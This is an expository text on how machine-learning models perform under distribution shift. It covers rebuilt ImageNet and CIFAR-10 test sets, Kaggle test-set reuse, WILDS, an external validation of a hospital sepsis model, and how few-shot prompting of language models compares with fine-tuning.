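The theoretical bounds for shifted data allow almost any outcome, so researchers have to measure how trained models do on new data. On new datasets, absolute accuracy drops a lot, but the ranking of the models stays largely the same. Most of the measurements date from 2019 to 2021 and cover image classifiers and small language models that are long out of date, so the error rates don't describe current models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* reviewed the evidence on ImageNet in 2025, and the main pattern still held.

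### Rebuilding two test sets

One way to check a benchmark score is to build a new test set in the same way as the original. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new pictures from the larger collection that the original pictures came from, and two graduate students replaced the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they returned to the original source, Flickr, and took photographs uploaded at around the same time as the old ones. They paid online workers to check the photographs under instructions that closely matched the originals, and kept 10,000.

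Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. When models were allowed five guesses per picture, the best model of 2018 fell from 96 to 90 per cent, just above the 89 per cent that the winner of the 2013 ImageNet competition had scored on the old pictures.

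Let $S$ be the old test set, drawn from $D$, and $S'$ the new one, drawn from $D'$. The rise in a model's error has three parts:

$$\hat R_{S'}-\hat R_S=\big(\hat R_{S'}-R_{D'}\big)+\big(R_{D'}-R_D\big)+\big(R_D-\hat R_S\big)$$

The first part is sampling error on the new set, which is about one point either way for 10,000 pictures, far too small to explain the drop. The second is the difference between the two distributions. The third includes any overfitting from reusing the old test set. This was the obvious candidate in 2019, because researchers had been tuning their models on both benchmarks for almost ten years.

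If reuse were the main cause, recent models should have lost the most, since they came out of the longest run of tuning. In fact they lost the least. The best CIFAR-10 model fell by 2.9 points, from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent, and a much older type of model fell by 12.5, from 85.6 to 73.1. Straight lines fit the results well:

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } a_{\text{new}}\approx1.69\,a_{\text{old}}-72.7\qquad\text{ImageNet: } a_{\text{new}}\approx1.11\,a_{\text{old}}-20.2$$

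Both slopes are above 1, so each point gained on the old test set went with more than a point on the new one. The order of the models also hardly changed. The first-placed ImageNet model came third on the new pictures and the fourth-placed one came first, but both scored 72.2 per cent on them. AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was 64th on both lists. Recht and colleagues point out that their data do not rule out that reuse of the old test set inflated every model's score on it by about the same amount.

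The team thinks the difference in distribution is the likelier cause, and a further experiment shows that a small change in how photographs are chosen can produce such a difference. At least ten workers looked at each candidate photograph, and its selection frequency is the share of them who picked it as an example of its class. The new test set matched the old one's selection frequencies as closely as possible. The team then built two more test sets from the same pool. On the first, which used photographs that at least 70 per cent of workers had selected, average accuracy was only 3.2 points below that on the original test set. On the second, which used the ten most-selected photographs in each class, it was 2.1 points above. All three new sets had correct labels and came from Flickr, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between the easiest and the hardest. That is about the same as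 the spread in accuracy among all the convolutional networks (the standard design for images at the time) that came after AlexNet.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a problem with the matching. A selection frequency measured with about ten workers is noisy. Poor examples are common in a raw pool of Flickr photographs, so a photograph from that pool that scores 0.7 is more likely to have done so by luck than an image with the same score that had already passed ImageNet's checks. The new set was therefore harder than its selection frequencies suggested. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

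### Test-set reuse in competitions

A rebuilt test set always differs a little from the original, so it can't fully separate the effects of test-set reuse from those of distribution shift. Kaggle competitions separate the two better. Kaggle divides each test set into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout, and a private part that decides the final ranking. The division is usually random, so both parts follow the same distribution, and a larger gap between public and private scores than chance would explain suggests overfitting to the public part.

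*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions and found little overfitting. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private accuracy was within two points, and it was about equally likely to go in either direction. The busiest of these had 35,247 submissions, and its private scores still followed the public ones closely. The top tenth of submissions should be the most overfitted, but in the four largest competitions their public and private scores differed by about one point at most.

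Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps. In one, the split was not i.i.d., and the other four had test sets that were very small or effectively small. One of these had a public set of 90 items, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people, a more extreme form of the MNIST clustering problem. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set that many people will reuse, and they suspect distribution shift is a more pressing problem than reuse.

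In *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Miller (2022) offers a reason why reusing test sets caused so little overfitting. The worst-case construction, in which a majority vote of random classifiers gets a high test score, needs many models that make different mistakes. Real models on the same benchmark make very similar predictions, and Miller proves that this similarity protects against overfitting. He also rebuilt the test set of SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia passages, and found no sign of overfitting after more than five years of heavy use. But all the models scored substantially lower on questions he collected about texts from other sources.

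### Accuracy on a line

On these rebuilt test sets, a classifier's old score closely predicts its new one, a far more regular pattern than the bounds require. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model that would produce such a pattern, although they don't claim it is the true explanation. In this model, every picture has a difficulty $\tau$, every classifier has a skill $s$, and the probability of a right answer is $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

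Suppose the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The classifier is right when a standard normal variable $Z$ is below $s-\tau$, which is the same as $Z+\tau<s$. The sum $Z+\tau$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2+1$, so the accuracy is

$$\alpha=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Writing this for two test sets and eliminating $s$ gives a straight line between the transformed accuracies:

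$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_2)=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+1}{\sigma_2^2+1}}\;\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_1)+\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

If the new pictures are harder on average but equally varied, the slope is 1 and every classifier moves down by the same amount on this scale. The CIFAR-10 figures fit this well. The best model goes from 2.14 to 1.70 on the transformed scale. A middling one, which fell from 93.0 to 84.9 per cent, goes from 1.48 to 1.03, and the weakest goes from 1.06 to 0.62. All three lose about 0.45, which is a drop of 2.9 percentage points for the best model and 12.5 for the weakest, so the smaller drops of the better models need not mean that they were especially robust. The argument about reuse still holds, because overfitting should have made later models lose more on the transformed scale.

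Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely the pattern holds in *Accuracy on the Line*, with more than 3,000 models and 100,000 evaluations. $R^2$, the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for ImageNet models on the rebuilt ImageNet test set. It was 0.984 for models that classified land use in satellite images from later years, scored on the region where each did worst. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training example, fell on the same lines as neural networks.

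Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. In the Camelyon17 dataset, models detect tumours in patches of tissue, and the new data come from a hospital absent from the training set. Among models with about 95 per cent accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50 per cent (chance) to 95 per cent. The pattern also failed under some artificial corruptions, such as added Gaussian noise. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, and the fit for those trained from scratch was poor ($R^2$ of 0.536).

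Models with higher held-out accuracy can even do worse in deployment. Suppose that in the cow and camel pictures the background matches the label 95 per cent of the time in training and 50 per cent in deployment, while the shape gives the right label 85 per cent of the time in both. Where the two disagree, each model in a series follows the background in a share $p$ of the pictures and the shape in the rest. Its accuracy is $0.85+0.10p$ on held-out training data and $0.85-0.35p$ in deployment. These models also lie on a line, but accuracy in deployment falls by 3.5 points for each point gained on the held-out test.

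Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that on some real-world datasets, models with better in-distribution scores did worse out of distribution. They argue that earlier studies could have missed this pattern because of the models those studies compared. If researchers all train by ERM and keep only the models with the best held-out scores, their comparisons leave out models that score lower on held-out data but do better on other distributions.

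Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, compared several training methods on the coloured digits, where colour agrees with the label in most training images and disagrees in most test images. ERM got 83.6 per cent right on images coloured like the first training set and 28.3 per cent right on images with the colours reversed. A variant of IRM got 58.2 per cent and 42.8 per cent. Someone who chose between these two models by their scores on the familiar colouring would have picked the one that did worse on the reversed images. Results on this dataset depend heavily on the training set-up, and the earlier comparison, in which ERM scored 10 per cent on reversed colours, used a different one.

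### Rankings on a different dataset

Rebuilt test sets are designed to stay close to the originals. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2025), Shirali and Hardt built a test set that differed more. They recreated ImageNet's classes from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, and chose pictures by their captions alone. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on these pictures. ImageNet's makers had people check whether each image showed the class, which favours typical, easily recognised examples. Searching by caption introduces much less of this bias, because a caption carries only limited information about the picture. This fits the selection-frequency experiment, where the photographs that most workers picked were also the easiest for the models.

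In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether a very different benchmark would have led the field to the same designs. Their dataset has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, like ImageNet, but none of the classes are the same. A program, rather than human labellers, labelled the images by matching web captions to dictionary definitions, so many of the labels are wrong. They took nine network designs from the ImageNet era and later, and trained each from scratch on the new data with the same tuning budget.

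The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracies ranged from 57 to 85 per cent on ImageNet and from roughly 40 to 60 per cent on ImageNot. The best design was about one and a half times as accurate as the weakest on both datasets, but no one could have predicted its accuracy on ImageNot from its accuracy on ImageNet.

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes that model rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks, because the scores do not replicate. He adds that rankings are less stable for language models, partly because the models differ in how much their training data resembled the test.

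In the ImageNot experiment, Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every image-classifier design on the new data, so the results support a choice of design by someone who will train on their own examples. The results are weaker evidence about a finished model that is deployed unchanged, and Camelyon17 is a reason for caution in that case. The nine designs also span a decade of progress and differ widely in accuracy, which makes their order easier to reproduce than that of designs with similar accuracy. Salaudeen and Hardt also note that an earlier study by Kornblith and colleagues found less consistent rankings on smaller and older datasets, although accuracy on those datasets still correlated strongly with accuracy on ImageNet.

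Rankings also become less informative as models approach the accuracy of the labels themselves. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' scores on the original ImageNet labels with their scores on a corrected set. The two scores had a close linear relation for the less accurate half of the models, but a weaker one for the rest. Several of the more accurate models agreed with the corrected labels more often than the original labels did. For these models, a higher score on the original labels may partly reflect a better fit to the labellers' mistakes.

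### Shifts in practical applications

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are research exercises. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets from applications in which the data change for practical reasons, such as a new hospital, a new camera or a new group of users. They trained standard models on each by ERM and also tried three methods designed for shift. One was IRM. Another, group DRO, minimises the loss on the worst-off group in the training data. The third, CORAL, penalises differences between sources in the means and covariances of a network's internal features. The results for three of the datasets, in per cent, were:

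| Task and measure | ERM, familiar data | ERM, shifted data | CORAL, shifted | IRM, shifted | Group DRO, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue from a new hospital (accuracy) | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Animal species at new cameras (macro F1) | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Toxic comments (accuracy on the worst demographic group) | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

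Macro F1 combines missed animals and false identifications into one score per species, then averages the scores, so rare species count as much as common ones. For toxic comments, the "familiar" figure is the average over all comments, which doesn't show that accuracy was 56 per cent on the group where the model did worst.

Drops like these can occur because the model fails to cope with the change or because the new data are harder for any model. Koh and colleagues separate the two causes where they can by training a second model on a mixture that includes data from the new places. In one dataset, models locate heads of wheat in photographs of fields. A model trained only on other regions scored 49.6 per cent on the test regions, and one whose training data included those regions scored 63.3 per cent. The photographs were therefore not too hard in themselves, and the 13.7-point difference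 is a fairly direct measure of how much the shift lowered the score. The ImageNet replication had no such comparison.

WILDS cannot show how common large drops in performance are, because its datasets were chosen for having them. The paper also describes realistic shifts that reduced performance only slightly, such as changes of location when recognising objects from a car, and changes of product category or year when judging whether reviews were favourable.

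None of the three special methods was consistently better than ERM. On the tissue data, all three had a lower average than ERM, but repeated ERM runs had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so the small difference from group DRO is weak evidence that ERM is better. On toxic comments, however, all three clearly beat ERM, and group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 14 points. In that task, every group appears in the training data and the developer knows which comments mention which group, which is the information group DRO needs. When a model is used with a new hospital or camera, group DRO can only protect against the worst case among those in the training data.

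Why ERM holds up so well is still under study. Zheng and Teng argue that it comes close to an invariant rule, one that works equally well in every environment, when the training environments differ enough from one another. They start with a regression. A cause $z_1$ determines the outcome through $y=\gamma z_1+\varepsilon_1$, where the noise $\varepsilon_1$ has variance $b$. A second feature, $z_2=y+\varepsilon_2$, is a noisy copy of the outcome and works as a shortcut; its noise has variance $c$. Least squares then gives

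$$\hat y=\frac{c}{b+c}\,\gamma z_1+\frac{b}{b+c}\,z_2$$

A noisier shortcut gets less weight. In one of the two datasets, $b$ is 1 and $c$ takes the values 1, 2 and 3 in three environments. Its average is 2, so the shortcut's weight in the pooled data is a third. In the other dataset, $c$ runs from 1 to 30 in thirty environments, and the weight falls to about 0.06.

They then left colour's agreement with the label at 90 per cent in one training set of coloured digits and lowered it from 80 to 50 per cent in the other, which raised ERM's accuracy on the reversed images from 28.3 to 49.5 per cent. IRM still did better, at 57.4 per cent, and a network given the digits in grey reached 64.5 per cent.

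This improvement may, however, have come from colour becoming a weaker predictor on average, rather than from the differences between environments. ERM pools its data and ignores which set an image came from, so equal parts of 90 and 50 per cent agreement give the same pooled data as two sets with 70 per cent each, between which colour does not vary at all. Colour's average agreement with the label fell from 85 to 70 per cent. The shape of a digit predicts the label 75 per cent of the time, because a quarter of the images were deliberately mislabelled. Shape therefore became the better predictor, and ERM moved towards it. Collecting data from varied places can still help if the added places weaken the shortcut on average. Zheng and Teng used only synthetic data, and they note that developers usually do not know how much their training data vary in the relevant way.

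### A sepsis model at a new hospital

All these results come from research datasets. Miller mentions systems for detecting pneumonia and sepsis that failed badly when moved from one hospital to another. The best-known case of a model in routine use is Epic Systems' sepsis model. Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, built it to estimate a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

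*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67 per cent. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843, about one in eight, involved sepsis.

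The difference between 0.63 and Epic's figure could have several causes. The patients may have differed, and so may the local testing and treatment habits that shape the records. The two evaluations may also have defined sepsis differently, and so used different labels. The local figure matters to a hospital deciding whether to switch on the alerts, whatever the cause of the difference. The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model, so these numbers describe the older version.

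### Old failures and newer models

Researchers often cite a failure long after better models have replaced the ones that failed. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, objects to this practice, and his main example comes from SQuAD. In 2017 Jia and Liang altered its test passages automatically in ways that misled the leading systems but not human readers. The original paper was sound, but later papers cited it as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Bowman collected the scores of newer models on two versions of the altered test. They are F1 scores, which here measure the overlap between the words of the model's answer and those of a correct one:

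| Model | Year | Original SQuAD | Altered, first version | Altered, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet ensemble | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

On the first version, the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 61 points to 31 in two years, and the drop from the original test score shrank from 42 points to 20. Unlike the 2017 systems, BERT and XLNet were pre-trained on large amounts of general text before being trained on the task. Bowman knew of no results for newer models on these tests.

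He also checked how far research on models' weaknesses lags behind the newest models. In a random sample of ten such papers from a 2021 conference, none examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and half studied only BERT. A reader of these papers would be comparing the newest models' successes with much older models' failures. The difference in performance can be large. On one small test of common-sense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance, while the later DeBERTa reached 96 per cent.

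Bowman also raises a problem with test sets made only of questions that a particular model gets wrong. That model scores zero on such a set however good it is in general, and similar models will do badly too. Even a careful person could score zero on a set made of the questions where their judgement differs from the majority's. An absolute score on such a test is therefore not a valid estimate of how often a model fails in ordinary use.

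## How prompting a language model does without a training sample of the task

After pre-training BERT and XLNet, the later models in Bowman's comparison, developers trained them on SQuAD's training set of almost 90,000 questions. Most people who use a language model today skip that step. They describe the task in the model's input, sometimes with a few worked examples, and leave its parameters unchanged. The model doesn't need to be trained on a labelled sample of the task, which changes where shortcuts can come from and what a test score depends on.

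### The next-token objective

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a text, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text of $T$ tokens gives the probability of the whole text:

$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Pre-training adjusts them to lower the average loss per token:

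$$\hat L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If the next token is "Polish" and the model gave it a probability of 60 per cent, the loss for that token is $-\ln 0.6$, or 0.51. With a probability of 1 per cent, the loss would be 4.6.

Training a language model to predict the next token is empirical risk minimisation. The input is the text so far and the label is the next token, so nobody has to annotate the text. The distribution is a mixture of texts that the developers chose. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Filtered web pages made up about 82 per cent of the available tokens but only 60 per cent of the training mix, because the team gave more weight to sources it considered better. Training went through Wikipedia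 3.4 times and through less than half of the web pages.

### A few-shot prompt, step by step

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the task is to name people's nationalities. The prompt has three lines. The first two are "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and the third stops after "Marie Curie was".

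The model receives the prompt as one sequence of tokens, with nothing to mark the first two lines as examples and the third as a question. It outputs a probability for each possible next token, and GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Processing the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so the examples don't affect its response to the next prompt. In-context learning is the improvement that comes from including examples in the input.

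To score GPT-3 on a benchmark, Brown and colleagues drew $K$ examples at random from the task's training set for each test item and placed them before the item. $K$ was usually between 10 and 100, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens the model could process at once. When the task called for a free-form answer, they let the model continue the text and compared the result with the reference answer.

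In multiple-choice tests, the team placed each option after the question and compared the probabilities that the model gave the options, so the model did not have to write anything. Total probability puts long options at a disadvantage, because it is a product of more factors. For most tasks, the team therefore compared the average probability per token (the geometric mean). Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.20, and another has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. The second option has a lower total probability, 0.15, but a higher average per token, 0.53. For a few benchmarks, the team instead divided each option's probability by its probability after "Answer:" alone, which corrects for phrases that are common anywhere. They did this because it raised the scores on development data.

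The score therefore depends on the prompt format and the scoring rule as well as the model, and changing the wording or order of the examples can also affect it.

### Fine-tuning on a benchmark's own data

When GPT-3 appeared, the usual practice was to fine-tune language models. In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, Linzen (2020) describes this paradigm in three steps: developers pre-train a model on a corpus of any size, fine-tune it on a training set for the task, and test it on items from the same distribution as that training set. He calls this "Pretraining-Agnostic Identically Distributed" evaluation, and he objects both to disregarding the size of the pre-training corpus and to testing on the same distribution as the training set.

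The first objection is that the leaderboards ignored how much text each model was pre-trained on. Linzen estimates that BERT's corpus had 3.3 billion words and that T5, released a year later, had a corpus of about 130 billion. A person hears fewer than 100 million words before adulthood. T5 scored more than 20 points higher than BERT on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, although the two models had similar designs and training objectives. This comparison may be useful to an engineer who wants the best available model, but it does not show which design learns best from a given amount of text.

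His second objection, a familiar one, is that a model can score well by relying on shortcuts. In natural language inference, a model has to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers paid online workers to write the second sentences, and workers who needed a contradiction often just inserted "not". Models fine-tuned on such data tend to answer "contradiction" whenever they meet a negation, even when the second sentence follows from the first, as "the man is not sleeping" follows from "the man is awake". A random split puts this pattern in both the training and the test set, so a model that relies on it scores well on both.

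Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, distinguish learning a task from learning a dataset. They fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD, where it reached an F1 of 86.5, and then tested it on other datasets of questions about texts. On TriviaQA, whose questions come from trivia enthusiasts, it scored 35.6. A version trained on several datasets, including TriviaQA, scored 72.5, so the questions were not too hard for BERT. Both BERT and an older model also needed about 40,000 labelled examples of a task before their scores levelled off.

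A program that has learned to tell good film reviews from bad ones may fail on reviews of other products, because "runs for a long time" is praise for a battery-operated toothbrush but not obviously for a film (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, *Language Models*, 2023).

Linzen recommends benchmarks that consist only of test items, so that nobody can fine-tune on them, and he wants to favour models that need minimal instruction.

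### What prompting avoids

Brown and colleagues give three reasons for moving away from fine-tuning. Labelled data are expensive to collect for every new task, and people can do most language tasks from a short instruction or a couple of examples. They also worry that a large model, which can pick up very fine patterns, may learn spurious correlations from the narrow data used for fine-tuning. They conclude that a fine-tuned model with a human-level benchmark score may be worse at the underlying task than the score suggests.

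The results in 2020 were mixed. Brown and colleagues say that few-shot results had until then been much worse than those of the best fine-tuned models. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent of questions correctly with only an instruction and 71.2 per cent when also given examples. The second score was higher than the 68.0 per cent of a fine-tuned system that could look up documents. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 reached 29.9 per cent, against 36.6 per cent for a fine-tuned version of T5. It also did poorly on some tests of inference and reading comprehension. Language models have improved greatly since then, and those in public use have also had further training on instructions and rewarded tasks, so the argument below applies most directly to a model straight from pre-training.

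Prompting does not fit a model's parameters to a labelled sample of the task, so the model cannot learn a shortcut that exists only in that sample. For example, if the workers who wrote an inference dataset overused "not" in contradictions, a model that never trained on their sentences would not learn from them to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction.

A prompted model can still pick up a pattern, including a bad one, from the examples in its prompt. Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, tested a later GPT-3 model on questions about social stereotypes. Some questions gave too little information to answer, so the right response was "cannot tell". With eight varied examples in the prompt, the model got 96.8 per cent of these underspecified questions right, and 76.0 per cent of the questions with a definite answer. When all eight examples were underspecified questions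 answered with the stereotype, it got 2.6 per cent of the underspecified questions right. When all eight examples had the answer "cannot tell", it got 99.9 per cent of the underspecified questions right but only 13.2 per cent of those with a definite answer. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024) treats such misleading patterns in the context as a problem that better training methods should reduce.

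A model can also learn shortcuts during pre-training. Brown and colleagues note that even when the prompt contains no examples, the model can still rely on a correlation that runs through the whole corpus.

The held-out guarantee still applies to a prompted score if the pre-training text did not contain the test items and nobody used them to choose the model, the prompt or the scoring rule. It then covers only further items from the same distribution in the same prompt format.

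In supervised learning, the training error and the test error measure the same thing on two samples from one distribution. The pre-training loss, however, measures how well a model predicts the next token of its corpus, and no theorem guarantees that a model with a low loss will reach a given accuracy on a prompted task. The average loss can barely change even when the model gets much worse at a rare kind of text. If one token in a million answers a question of a certain kind, and the loss on those tokens rises by 10, the model becomes useless for such questions while its average loss rises by only 0.00001.

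### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

If pre-training only rewards predicting ordinary text, it is odd that examples in a prompt help. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the coherence of documents. A short biography tends to go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation, while a recipe goes from ingredients to steps. To predict the later parts of a document well, a model has to infer from the earlier parts what kind of document it is. In the same way, to continue a prompt with examples well, it has to infer the task from the examples.

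Call the hidden kind of document a concept $c$. A model that has learned the distribution of its corpus exactly predicts

$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{c}p(\text{answer}\mid c,\text{prompt})\;p(c\mid\text{prompt})$$

It averages over the concepts and weights each by its probability given the prompt. The examples change those weights by Bayes' rule.

Suppose there are only two candidates. After "Albert Einstein was", the text might give a nationality or an occupation, and in the corpus occupations are nine times as common. The prior odds for the nationality task are then 1 to 9. Let each example in the prompt be four times as probable under the nationality task as under the other one. After $n$ examples the odds are

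$$\frac{1}{9}\times4^{\,n}$$

One example gives odds of 4 to 9, a probability of 31 per cent. Two give 16 to 9, or 64 per cent, three give 64 to 9, or 88 per cent, and after five the probability is over 99 per cent. The parameters do not change during this process. But if the nationality task had a probability of exactly zero in the corpus, the odds start at zero and stay there however many examples are given.

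Prompts also differ from ordinary documents. In a biography, "German" is hardly ever followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join between two examples is misleading evidence. If a join halves the odds of the right task, each example multiplies them by 2 instead of 4, and the model needs four examples to reach 64 per cent. If a join divides them by 5, each further example makes the right task less likely. Xie and colleagues prove that with unlimited examples the prediction reaches the lowest possible error, provided that the evidence inside each example outweighs the misleading evidence at the joins. The proof also requires that the model fits the corpus distribution perfectly, that the documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models (a simple kind of random process), and that the task is among the concepts in the corpus.

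The team then generated an artificial corpus of 1,000 documents from five concepts and trained small models on it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of examples in the prompt. Extra examples did not help when the corpus contained only one concept. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from concepts that were not in the corpus, as one would expect if those concepts have a prior probability of zero.

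These experiments also show that pre-training loss and prompted accuracy can be only loosely related. Two transformers (the standard design for language models), with 12 and 16 layers, both had a loss of 1.33 on held-out text. Their accuracies on prompts were 81.2 and 84.7 per cent, a difference within the margins of error. An LSTM, an older design, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but an accuracy of 95.8 per cent, which is higher than both transformers by well over the margins of error.

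*The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) lists several later versions of the Bayesian account, but researchers dispute whether it describes real language models. A Bayesian's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after the next observation, because otherwise they could predict which way they will change their mind. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a 2024 study that found that large language models violate this condition and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian.

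### How many tasks pre-training has to cover

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tests whether prompting works only for tasks that the corpus already contains, as it would if no prompt could overcome a prior of zero. The experiment uses tasks that can be counted, each a list of eight coefficients $w$. A prompt contains up to 16 pairs of an input $x$ and an output $y=w\cdot x+\text{noise}$, and the model has to predict each $y$ from the pairs before it. The team drew $M$ tasks at random, trained a transformer on an unlimited supply of fresh examples of those tasks, and then tested it on new tasks.

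The best possible predictor for the training tasks treats them as a complete list. It estimates the coefficients as a weighted average of those it knows:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}a_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad a_i\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and a task gets more weight the better it fits the examples. With a single coefficient and a list that contains only the values 1 and 3, examples generated with 2.5 would push the estimate towards 3, however many there were. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, has no list:

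$$\hat w=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

The rows of $X$ are the inputs so far. With enough examples, this estimate approaches 2.5.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the list, nearly perfect on those tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, it began to beat the list on new ones. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training on the same tasks made the transformer more like the list, while above it more training made it more like ridge regression, and it solved new tasks nearly optimally. The threshold rose only moderately for harder problems, roughly doubling each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32.

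The list has the lowest possible pre-training loss. Above the threshold, then, the transformer solved new tasks because it did not fully minimise that loss, and it would have done worse on them if it had.

The new tasks were new only in a narrow sense. The team drew them from the same normal distribution as the training tasks, so the i.i.d. assumption held for the tasks themselves. A deployed model may get a task from a distribution that nobody sampled. Raventós and colleagues also say it is unclear how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them, so nobody can check whether a language model is above or below such a threshold. Their results suggest that a larger corpus can't replace a more varied one, because below the threshold extra data made the transformer worse at new tasks.

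### Prompting and fine-tuning under shift

Si and colleagues compared the same GPT-3 model with fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They put 8 or 16 examples in the prompt, taken from the data that RoBERTa had trained on, and tested both models on similar data and on shifted data. The scores are F1 for the first row and accuracy for the others:

| Shift | RoBERTa, familiar | RoBERTa, shifted | GPT-3, familiar | GPT-3, shifted |
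|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about texts from new sources | 81.6 | 62.1 | 79.8 | 77.2 |
| Text altered to mislead models | 91.7 | 51.7 | 84.2 | 69.3 |
| Small edits that change the right answer | 86.1 | 71.1 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| Inference where shared words mislead | 89.1 | 77.1 | 77.6 | 75.3 |
| Paraphrases where shared words mislead | 89.0 | 39.5 | 83.5 | 73.7 |

GPT-3's score fell less in every row, and after the shift it was higher in four of the five. In the fourth row, RoBERTa still scored higher, and GPT-3's drop was small partly because it had started much lower. A user who expects shifted data should compare models by their scores on those data, whatever the size of the drop.

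Some of the other rows also deserve less weight. Researchers designed the last two tests to catch models trained on two particular datasets, and GPT-3 had not been fine-tuned on either, so the comparison was not quite even. Si and colleagues say that the datasets behind the other rows also target weaknesses of language models. The first row still comes closest to an ordinary change of source, because its shifted questions come from six other collections. In that row, RoBERTa lost 19.5 points and GPT-3 lost 2.6.

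For the first row, the team also put examples from the new sources in GPT-3's prompt, and the score was again 77.2. They suggest that the examples mostly indicate which task to do and matter less as a sample of the inputs. This fits the account of Xie and colleagues, in which examples select a task the model already learned in pre-training. It also fits GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues reported 76.2 per cent with no examples and 86.4 per cent with several in a fill-in-the-blank format, which made it clear that the answer should be exactly one word.

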